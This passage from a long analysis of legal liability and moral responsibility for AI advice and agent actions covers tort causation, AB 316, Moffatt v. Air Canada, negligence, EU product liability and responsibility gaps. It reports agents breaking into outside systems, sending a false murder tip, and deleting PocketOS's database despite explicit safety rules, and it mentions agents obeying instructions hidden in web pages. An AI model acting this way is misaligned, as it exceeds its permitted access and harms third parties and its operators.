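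The incentive to pretend that a person reviews decisions also depends on what the lender avoids by doing so. In the EU, a real reviewer can make a prohibited decision lawful. In the UK, the automated rejection is usually lawful already, so a nominal reviewer would save the lender only the cost of the safeguards. The UK's more permissive rule therefore gives companies less reason to pretend, but also less reason to employ a real reviewer.

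A lender cannot take its software out of the AI Act's high-risk class by appointing a nominal reviewer. But the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a company might appoint someone who provides it only on paper. The FDA's criteria instead tempt companies to name doctors as the intended users of software that patients will mostly use, or to add explanations that no doctor has time to read.

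### Certainty or real influence

The main argument for a formal test is that people can tell in advance whether they are obeying the law. The CJEU did not specify how strongly a lender must draw on a score before producing the score counts as a decision. It is enough if the bank refuses applicants with poor scores in "almost all cases", but the judgment does not settle what happens if the bank refuses 70% of them. SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses its scores, and the same score could be a decision when one bank receives it but only information when another does. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the judgment attracted attention because it extended Article 22 to companies that only supply a score.

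The UK test has a similar problem. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming, nine months after the new rules took effect. A court can usually establish whether somebody had the opportunity to refuse, so a formal test would need little guidance. Establishing how much that person influenced the result may require records of how long they spent on the review, what they could see and how often they disagreed.

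The argument for a substantive test is that a person's presence alone doesn't protect anyone. Reviewers often miss errors even when looking for them, and a formal test would give a company the same legal benefit whether its reviewer caught nine in ten errors or none. It would also treat the first and second versions of the loan software as safe by definition, even though the applicant ranked 900th could reasonably object.

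The substantive test seems better for decisions like these, because the reviewer is there to protect somebody who has no say in how the lender works. Regulators could also remove much of the uncertainty by publishing what they will treat as evidence of meaningful involvement, such as a minimum time per case or results from tests with planted errors. The Dutch authority has already developed guidelines on meaningful intervention, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). In the UK, ministers can go further and specify by regulation which cases do or do not involve a person meaningfully. They could use that power to set demanding standards that lenders can plan around, or to accept reviews as brief as the clerk's 20 seconds.

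## Who is legally liable when advice or an agent's action causes harm

Tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongs outside a contract, mostly determines who must pay when software causes harm, while data protection law and device regulation govern how companies may use the software. A claimant normally has to show that the defendant caused the harm. If a person's decision came between the software and the harm, the defendant may be able to argue that the person caused it instead.

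### When a person's decision breaks the chain

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, two legal philosophers, set out the classic account of legal causation in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, somebody throws a lit cigarette into bracken and starts a small fire. The fire is about to die when a second person deliberately pours petrol on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that the second person caused the forest fire and the first did not. If an ordinary breeze had revived the flames instead, the first person would have caused it.

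A later act breaks the chain in this way only if it is free, deliberate and informed, which pressure, mistake or ignorance can prevent. The clerk who types a thief's account number into the bank's website acts freely but doesn't know whose account it is, so the chain between the program and the loss stays intact. It would break if the clerk were working with the thief. Bad advice often misinforms the person who acts on it, so that person's involvement gives the adviser less legal protection than one might expect.

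Another person's fully informed act does not always relieve the defendant of liability, because courts also consider whether the act was foreseeable. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief acted freely and knowingly, but the decorator was still liable because a thief getting in was the very thing that locking the door would have prevented. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American case law, has the same rule for cases where the likelihood of another person's act is what makes the defendant's conduct careless.

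A user might follow a chatbot's instructions to mix two cleaning products and produce a poisonous gas. If the user only wanted to clean a drain and did not know about the gas, the choice to mix them was not informed. But if the user knew about the gas and intended to poison a flatmate, the chatbot's maker could be liable only if it had a duty to guard against deliberate poisoning, which is much harder to establish.

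### The learned intermediary rule

Under American law, manufacturers must normally warn the people who use a product about its dangers, but the maker of a prescription drug can meet this duty by adequately warning the doctor who prescribes it. The reason is that the doctor knows the patient, can weigh the risks against the benefits, and has to approve the drug before the patient can get it. A federal appeals court called the doctor a "learned intermediary" in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), and courts still use the term.

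The rule only determines whom the maker must warn, so a maker can still be liable for a vague warning or a contaminated batch of pills. Courts have also limited the rule where the doctor's role is smaller. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's highest court held that a company could not rely fully on the rule after advertising a contraceptive directly to patients. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), California's highest court held that a patient may win even if a stronger warning would not have changed the doctor's recommendation. The patient can instead show that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment.

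A company that sells dose-suggesting software to hospitals might ask a court to extend the learned intermediary rule to the pharmacist or doctor who reviews each dose. The analogy is reasonable if the software explains its suggestions and flags doubtful data, because the reviewer then has something to judge. It is weak if the screen shows only a misread weight and a dose that matches it. A chatbot that advises the public has no learned intermediary, because its advice goes directly to a reader who probably knows less about the subject than a doctor would.

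### Why acting removes a defence without proving fault

When a program directs a pump to deliver insulin without anyone approving the dose, the program's maker cannot argue that a doctor's or patient's decision broke the chain of causation between the program and the harm. Likewise, a company whose software pays a supplier by itself cannot argue that a person chose to make the payment.

Another person's act might break the chain of causation between the agent's maker and the harm. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the maker can argue that the criminal is responsible. Whether that argument succeeds will probably depend on whether the attack was foreseeable, and developers have known about this kind of attack for years.

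In a negligence claim, the claimant must prove carelessness as well as causation. Suppose a thief bribes a supplier's employee to confirm the thief's account by phone as the supplier's own, and the paying program then sends money to it. The program made the payment without a human decision, but if its maker and the company using it both took every sensible precaution, neither would owe anything in negligence.

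California has put a similar distinction into a statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They keep all other defences and may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies.

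AB 316 therefore bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it creates no new duty and doesn't make anyone liable without fault. Its definition of AI covers systems whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, so the law applies to chatbots as well as agents. A chatbot's maker may still argue that the user's own decision caused the harm, because that argument doesn't rely on the software's autonomy.

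### Liability for advice

Air Canada had already tried an excuse close to the one AB 316 rules out. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not in fact give the reduction after travel, as another page of the website explained. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused the refund.

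In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one page against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

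The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning is ordinary. Moffatt bought the tickets because of false information from a company that should have taken more care. The airline was liable even though its chatbot only gave advice and Moffatt freely chose to buy.

Checking an AI's claim before acting on it can prevent both harm and liability. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that this was untrue and published nothing. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT can be wrong and partly because the host had suffered no damage.

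The more serious cases against OpenAI concern users who died. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and discussed methods with him. Seven more suits followed in California that November, some over deaths and others over severe delusions. Courts have traditionally held that suicide breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's conduct and the death, except where the defendant caused the state of mind that led to the suicide or had a duty to prevent it. OpenAI's defense against the Raines relies partly on causation. The company attributes the harm in part to "misuse" of the product and says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

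A related case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned another company's chatbot and a 14-year-old's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the design had caused the death.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, after Florida did so in June. OpenAI also faced more than a dozen private suits. The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. This claim partly avoids the problem of the user's intervening decision, because the alleged wrong is what OpenAI told the public about its product. OpenAI points to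 the protections it has built for younger users.

### Negligence

When an AI agent's action causes harm, the most familiar legal claim is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused damage of a kind the law compensates.

American lawyers often explain the standard of care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

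*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss. The payment hold described earlier would stop 16 of the program's 20 wrong payments a year. If each one loses an average of $5,000, the hold saves $80,000 a year. A seller that left out a hold costing $10,000 a year would have trouble defending that choice. Courts seldom do this arithmetic, but they weigh the same factors. The evidence in a safety case therefore matters later in court, because a company that estimated its failure rate will have given the claimant a figure for *P*.

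Repeated accidents make the next one easier to foresee. The attorney Elimu Kajunju believes that only the first company whose agent broke into somebody else's systems could plausibly plead ignorance (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

Negligence law compensates people for losses, but not for hazards that cause none. The false murder tip left the Philadelphia police records in a state nobody wanted, but a claimant would struggle to show much damage. Much of the harm agents can do is also purely financial loss, and American courts are reluctant to award damages for that when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged, particularly between businesses that could have dealt with the risk in a contract.

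### Attributing the action to the business that uses the agent

An employer is usually liable for what employees do wrong in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and trained them. Strictly, this rule does not apply to software, even if it is called an "agent". In law an agent is a person who acts for another, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

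The tribunal in *Moffatt* didn't need the employment rule because it treated the chatbot's statement as Air Canada's own. This approach works well for statements and transactions, where the law mainly has to identify whose they are, but less well for accidents. An employee's carelessness makes the employer liable, but software can't be careless in the legal sense, so a claimant usually has to show that the people who built, chose or supervised it were careless. To get around this, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024 that the people behind an AI system be held to the standard of a reasonable person doing the same thing, whatever those people intended.

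### Contracts that an agent makes

Contract law covered automated transactions long before language models existed. Forty-nine American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that can start or respond to a transaction "without review or action by an individual". This definition is close to the test for an acting system. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if nobody knew what the agents were doing at the time. A federal law from 2000 also requires that the agent's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind.

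If a traveller's agent cancels a hotel booking instead of moving it, the hotel has received a valid cancellation through the traveller's account and will probably be entitled to rely on it. The 1999 Act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent, for example if a website gave them no chance to correct an error. It has no matching rule for mistakes made by an individual's own agent.

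In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court ruled on cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at roughly 250 times the market rate after a fault on a trading platform. Quoine, which ran the platform, reversed the trades and argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 must have known about the mistake. The court examined what B2C2's programmer had known when writing the program, found no such knowledge, and held that Quoine had no right to reverse the trades. It stressed that these programs always produced the same output from the same input. Examining the programmer's knowledge will be less useful for a language model, because its developer did not write its responses to particular offers.

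### Product liability and the new European directive

Under product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Courts have generally refused to apply this to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became gravely ill after relying on an encyclopaedia to identify wild mushrooms, and an American appeals court held that the book's ideas were not a product. The EU's highest court ruled similarly in *Krone* (2021), holding that bad advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and one of them suffered a toxic reaction.

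Product liability is easier to apply to an agent's actions than to a chatbot's words. If a program floods a cellar by opening a valve, it has malfunctioned as a machine might, and a court doesn't have to decide whether a sentence can be defective. The judge in *Garcia* kept the chatbot claims within product liability by separating the app's design from its words.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive settles that software is a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud, and that a developer of AI systems is a manufacturer. It applies to products that enter the market or service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The preamble also still excludes information, so a claim about a chatbot's bad advice may still fail where a claim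 about an agent's bad action would succeed.

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the claimant does not use for work.

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. Because such proof can be very hard to find inside an AI system, the directive requires a court to presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if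 technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

Two further provisions matter when several companies are involved. The manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced if someone else's act also contributed to the damage, although the manufacturer may recover part of the cost from that party afterwards. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) also points out that a company becomes a product's manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it. A deployer that rebuilds an agent and sells it on may therefore take on the developer's liability.

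### Hacking law and intent

Criminal law fits agents much less well. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. According to Johnson, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI had told them to go there. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, would not bring such a charge under the present statute.

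Law professor Paul Ohm illustrated the gap for the US Senate by suggesting that reports on the incident would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that Ohm extended the same criticism to civil claims under hacking laws in his testimony.

Kajunju's argument about repeated accidents is weaker here than in negligence. A company whose agents have broken into outsiders' computers several times knows enough about the risk to be required to take better precautions, but it may not know at the time that a particular agent is entering a particular computer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a human without anyone being liable under current law.

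### Ferguson on agents as tools

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he rejected the idea that AI agents "break loose" and have desires of their own. He argued that when a tool does what somebody told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026) quotes him as concluding that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

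According to Ferguson, companies had announced that systems escaped their control, but the audit trails (logs of what the systems received and did) showed that people had instructed the systems. Hennis reports that Reuters took the remarks to be aimed at developers who instruct agents. The FTC can already pursue companies that keep data breaches secret, and Ferguson suggested that it might use the same authority against AI developers.

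The claim about instructions is only partly true of the incidents described earlier. Anthropic told its models to attack a fictional target, but they broke into real systems. Nobody asked for the false murder tip. Unlike a hammer, an agent chooses many of its own steps, so its actions can be harmful even when its instructions are harmless.

Ferguson is more convincing in arguing that the software should not take the blame. Like AB 316, however, that position does not settle which of the people behind an agent should be blamed.

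Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, opposed the FTC's settlement with Rytr, arguing that the AI company should not be held liable. Rytr offered more than 40 AI writing tools, including one that wrote consumer reviews from a user's prompts. The FTC majority objected that the tool added specific details the user had never supplied to reviews that the user could then post as a genuine experience. According to Brinsa's (2026) summary in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Ferguson argued that a company supplying a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it unlawfully. Ferguson also warned that a broader rule would discourage innovation.

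The FTC, chaired by Ferguson, set aside the Rytr order in December 2025. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports that the agency acted on its own initiative, which it seems to have done only once or twice in the previous two decades.

Ferguson's two positions are compatible. Rytr's tool was advisory, because a fake review deceived nobody until a user posted it, and Ferguson held that user responsible. In the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer also deployed the agent and gave it its task, so the user worked for the developer. Ferguson's view is harder to apply when an ordinary customer gives an agent an innocent instruction and the agent then does something harmful. The customer had no bad purpose, and under the Rytr dissent the developer is not liable merely because its product could do harm.

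The remarks are not a legal rule, but the FTC has started to act. Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September. The statute also covers unfair practices that are *likely* to cause substantial injury, so the FTC can respond to a hazard before it causes a loss, which a negligence claimant generally cannot do.

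Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan, wanted far more enforcement against AI companies but also believes that existing law applies to them, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). Courts have rarely addressed the question, and AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) described it in August as untested for autonomous attacks.

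### Who could be liable for the PocketOS deletion

The deletion of PocketOS's database shows how these routes work when four companies share control. The "possible reply" in each row is an argument the company could make but has not made in court.

| Company | What it controlled | The case for liability | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model developer | The model's training, and its tendency to work around obstacles | A reasonable developer would have trained the model to stop and ask | It could not see the token or choose what the token allowed |
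| Cursor, the tool maker | Which commands the agent could run without approval | An agent should not delete stored data without asking | The customer chose the settings and supplied the workspace |
| Railway, the cloud host | What the token allowed, whether deletion was immediate, and where it kept backups | A delay or a confirmation step would have been cheap | It received a valid request from a customer's token |
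| PocketOS, the customer | The agent's access, the token left in a file, and any separate backup | It exposed its live database to an agent working on a test copy | Nobody had made clear how much the token could do |

Brinsa adds that PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, which the agent broke. This helps PocketOS rebut any suggestion that it ordered the deletion, but the company could still face the charge that it left a powerful token where the agent could find it.

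If California law applied, AB 316 would bar Anthropic, as the model's developer, from arguing in its defense that the agent deleted the database autonomously. Cursor and PocketOS would also be barred from this defense because they modified or used the model. All three could still blame one another. Railway neither developed nor used the AI in this event, so the statute would probably not stop it from blaming the agent, but that argument would help it little because its servers carried out the command immediately.

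A negligence claim by PocketOS would face two difficulties. PocketOS mostly lost time and business, and courts often leave such financial harm to contracts, which for software commonly cap what the seller must pay. PocketOS's own carelessness would also reduce any award. If the loss came to $100,000 and a court assigned PocketOS 40% of the fault, PocketOS could recover at most $60,000 from the others under California's system of comparative fault.

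The car rental businesses that lost their reservations had done nothing wrong. Their simplest claim would be against PocketOS, which had agreed to provide them with a working service. PocketOS could then try to recover the loss from its own suppliers, and they from theirs, until a contract term barred the claim.

The new European directive would not help any of them, because the deletion happened before the directive applied, the claimants are companies, and the data were for work. A family whose agent deletes their photographs in 2027 could claim against the agent's manufacturer without proving carelessness, although the photographs might be hard to value. If the family could restore them from a backup for free, they would probably have no loss to claim for.

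### Developers, deployers or users

**Developers** are best placed to know how a model behaves, and one improvement to a model protects everyone who uses it. They also hold most of the evidence, so a victim may be unable to prove what the developer did wrong. This problem of proof is the main argument for strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it took reasonable care. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build, and he offered this as an alternative to new regulation.

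Two proposals in Congress would make developers liable on different grounds. Stanciuc reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan goes further, holding them responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that the parties were still divided on 2 December. House Democrats were planning investigations and new safeguards, while Republicans complained that the government isn't enforcing existing laws.

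The objection to making developers liable for all losses is that they control only part of the system. Suppose a confirmation step at a cloud host would cost $2,000 and prevent a $100,000 loss, while changing the model to prevent the same loss would cost $1 million. A developer liable for the loss would pay it rather than change the model, and the host would have no reason to add the step. In theory the developer could pay the host to add it, but can't negotiate with every company whose servers an agent might reach.

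Deployers decide which accounts, data and machines an agent can use, and they profit from its work. They are also the party an outside victim can most likely identify. Hennis gives the example of a sales team that lets an agent merge duplicate customer records without review and loses a customer's history. The developer is responsible for faulty merging logic, and the team is responsible for granting the access and not testing the instruction first. But a deployer can't inspect a model's training, may not learn that an update has changed its behaviour, and may be too small to pay for the damage. Insurance would help cover the damage if insurers can price a risk with so little history.

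**Users** should be liable when they deliberately direct an agent to do harm. The operators who used Claude Code to break into companies chose their targets, and no plausible theory of liability excuses them. The case for liability is much weaker when the instruction is innocent. Somebody who asks an agent to tidy a folder usually can't see the agent's permissions or predict its steps. Making users liable would encourage them to read the agent's requests more carefully, but tests of human reviewers suggest this would prevent only a small share of dangerous actions.

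Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) gives an economic argument for putting the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. With agents, that party will vary from case to case, and a victim shouldn't have to identify it before suing. A better arrangement is to let an outside victim claim first from the business that deployed the agent, and let that business recover from a developer, tool maker or host whose design contributed. The deployer is easy to find, chose to connect the agent, and has contracts with at least some of the others. This would work badly if those contracts removed every right to recover, so the law would have to limit such terms. If the deployer can't pay, the victim should be able to claim directly from the developer. Individuals who use an agent at home would also need an exception, because they are closer to consumers of a product than to businesses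 running one.

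## Whether anyone is morally responsible for what an agent does

Suppose a company is cutting 40 jobs. A manager gives an agent the list, access to the personnel records and an email account, and tells it to send everyone on the list a dismissal letter. The list includes J. Martin in sales, but the agent sends the letter to J. Martin in accounts, whose job was never at risk. The accountant reads it on Friday evening and spends the weekend believing they have lost their job. Liability rules could settle who, if anyone, has to compensate the accountant, but not whether anyone has done wrong.

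### Four senses of responsibility

People who argue about who is responsible for an agent often mean different things by the word. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed four senses of it in 1968, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, work with a revised list. Four senses matter for the dismissal letter:

- Causing it. The agent's command sent the letter, and the manager's instruction helped to bring that about. A storm can be responsible for damage in this sense.
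- Having a duty to prevent it. Before any letters went out, the manager had a duty to make sure they would reach only the people on the list. The manager would have had this duty even if nothing had gone wrong.
- Being answerable for it. The accountant can fairly demand that somebody explain what happened and justify their part in it.
- Deserving blame for it. Somebody acted wrongly and has no good excuse.

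A person can be responsible in some of these senses and not in others. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver accidentally kills a child without being at fault. The driver caused the death but does not deserve blame. Still, it would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck and walk away. Kiener argues that the child's parents are entitled to an answer, even if it is only that the driver took every precaution and failed. On this view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers do not recognise answerability without fault as a form of moral responsibility.

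Safety engineering mostly assigns duties to prevent harm. Leveson holds designers responsible for the factors they can control in order to establish what they must do before an accident. Public argument after an accident is more often about blame. A manager who says "the agent did it" confuses cause with blame, because the manager may deserve blame even if the agent caused the harm. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) calls this excuse "responsibility laundering" and warns that granting AI systems legal personhood could make it official.

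### Advising a wrong and doing it

People usually blame the person who does a wrong more than the person who advised it. If one colleague suggests falsifying the accounts and another does it, the second made the final decision and could have refused, while the suggestion might have had no effect. Similarly, Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that someone who ordered a theft always had to repay the victim, but someone who advised it had to repay only if the advice had probably led to the theft.

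An adviser can also deserve more blame than the person who acts on the advice, as when a financial adviser tricks a trusting client into signing a fraudulent form.

This comparison assumes two people, either of whom could have refused because the act was wrong. A person who acts on software's advice is still a doer in the ordinary sense, though perhaps misinformed, but when the software itself acts, it is less clear that there is a doer to blame. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, assumes that autonomous weapons can decide and act but cannot be morally responsible, and calls such systems "merely minimal agents".

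But the manager in the dismissal case did more than advise. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes distinguished counsel, where the speaker gives reasons based on the listener's own benefit, from command, where the speaker expects obedience simply because he wills it. Telling an agent to send letters is a command, so the manager's position is much closer to the doer's than to that of a consultant who only recommended buying the agent.

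Kiener thinks it is a mistake to treat blame as a fixed amount that people divide between them. If two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment and either bullet would have killed, each is fully responsible for the death. By the same reasoning, a reckless manager is equally to blame whether the assistant is a careless human or a program, so replacing the human with software leaves no share of the blame unclaimed. But the company has lost a second person who might have noticed that there were two J. Martins.

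### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that learning machines can leave nobody responsible. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies what it will do, and the operator takes responsibility for using it that way. For example, someone who burns down a house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

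A learning machine has no such fixed specification. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing an expensive missed meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. As an argument about blame, the reasoning runs:

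1. People deserve blame for an event only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot predict or control its particular acts.
3. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore, when such an act does harm, nobody deserves blame for it.

Matthias leaves the third premise implicit. He concludes that society must either stop using these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) raises the same problem for autonomous weapons. He asks who would be responsible if one did what people would normally call a war crime.

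Unlike the lift, today's language models mostly do not retrain themselves while they work, but their developers still cannot predict each command a model will issue. Matthias also anticipated that agents would act out of their creator's sight, so the creator might learn of a fault only much later. Anthropic found the false murder tip in its logs more than two months after its model had sent it.

### Control over a risk

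Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that Matthias looks for control over the wrong thing. On Himmelreich's definition, a person controls an outcome if they could give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs if they give it and does not occur if they don't. The manager did not have this control over where the accountant's letter went, because in many similar situations the agent would have picked the right Martin. But the manager did control whether an agent sent out 40 letters, any of which might go to the wrong person.

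To show that this kind of control matters, Himmelreich imagines a killer who uses a machine to kill one of two people at random. The killer cannot control which of them dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

Matthias considered predicting machines' behaviour statistically but dismissed the idea because knowing how most lifts perform does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no errors. The example of the random killer suggests that he dismissed it too quickly, since a person can be responsible for taking a chance without knowing how it will turn out.

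The manager also knew, or should have known, that an error was possible. Himmelreich points out that anyone can foresee that mistakes will happen, and thinks the standard of foresight plausibly rises with the stakes. Suppose the agent had addressed 500 test letters without an error. Its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%. The chance of at least one wrong letter among the 40 could then be as high as:

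1 − (1 − 0.006)^40 ≈ 21%

Checking each name and address for 30 seconds would have taken the manager 20 minutes.

Controlling a risk is not enough to make someone blameworthy, because nearly everything people do carries some risk. Himmelreich accepts this and argues only that a commander can be answerable. In another of his examples, a mountain rescue commander orders a dangerous rescue, and both the climber and a ranger die. The commander must explain the decision, but deserves blame only if it was negligent or reckless. Even this limited conclusion counts against Matthias, whose definition of responsibility includes having to explain oneself.

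### Granting access as a blameworthy choice

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci go further and argue that choosing to use an unpredictable system can itself deserve blame. A military commander who deploys a weapon knowing it is unpredictable can be culpable when it kills civilians. The head of a car company can also be culpable for putting a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. They consider it more controversial to blame the engineers who built the system, because engineers have less power over such decisions.

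For agents, the equivalent choice is granting access. Nobody at PocketOS chose to delete the database, but people did choose to put an agent to work where it could find a powerful token. The manager chose to connect the agent to an email account that could reach every employee, rather than have the agent save drafts.

One objection is that this blames the manager for something other than the letter. In a footnote, Matthias similarly allows that a lift maker might be responsible for selling a system without advertising its dangers, but calls this "a different point". Some philosophers reply that a person can be responsible for a harm because of an earlier choice that led to it. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but deserves blame for the crash because they chose to drive. If these philosophers are right, the manager can deserve blame for the letter itself.

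This reply does not cover cases where granting access was reasonable. If the risk was small and everyone took sensible precautions, the harm cannot be traced to an earlier wrong. Simpson and Müller, whose 2016 argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, find this acceptable. Bridges sometimes collapse when no one is to blame, and society tolerates that if engineers have made the risk as low as they feasibly can.

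Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are unavoidable, but object that nobody has yet established what reasonable care with AI requires. They also worry about letting engineers set that standard, since engineers may believe they did enough when the people affected would disagree.

Responsibility gaps like this arose in large organisations before learning machines existed, because many people each contributed a little to a harm. Giessler (2026), in lecture slides that draw on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, applies the problem to agents. The user wanted the goal but not the harm, the operator set up the deployment but not the specific act, and the developer built the system but not this behaviour. On that account, everyone is responsible, but too weakly for it to have any effect. Kiener instead sees an abundance of responsibility in such cases, because having contributed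 only a little does not excuse anyone from answering for the harm.

### Whether the machine could be responsible

Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap and regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can take in new kinds of technology. People already correct a faulty agent, restrict what it can do or stop using it, and these responses resemble holding someone responsible.

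These responses are useful, but they don't fully replace blame. The agent could write the accountant a fluent apology, but the accountant would have little reason to think it was sincere. The manager also loses very little when the agent is switched off, and if that were the whole response, would have no more reason to check the names next time. The premise that machines cannot deserve blame therefore seems the safest of the three for present systems, and the premises about knowledge and control are easier to challenge.

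### The moral crumple zone

When nobody clearly deserves blame, people may blame somebody anyway. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall on a person who had limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's fullest example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft's computers stopped protecting it against a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although pilots recover from a stall by pushing it down. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and for a time one pushed the nose down while the other pulled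 it up.

The stall warning made things worse. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

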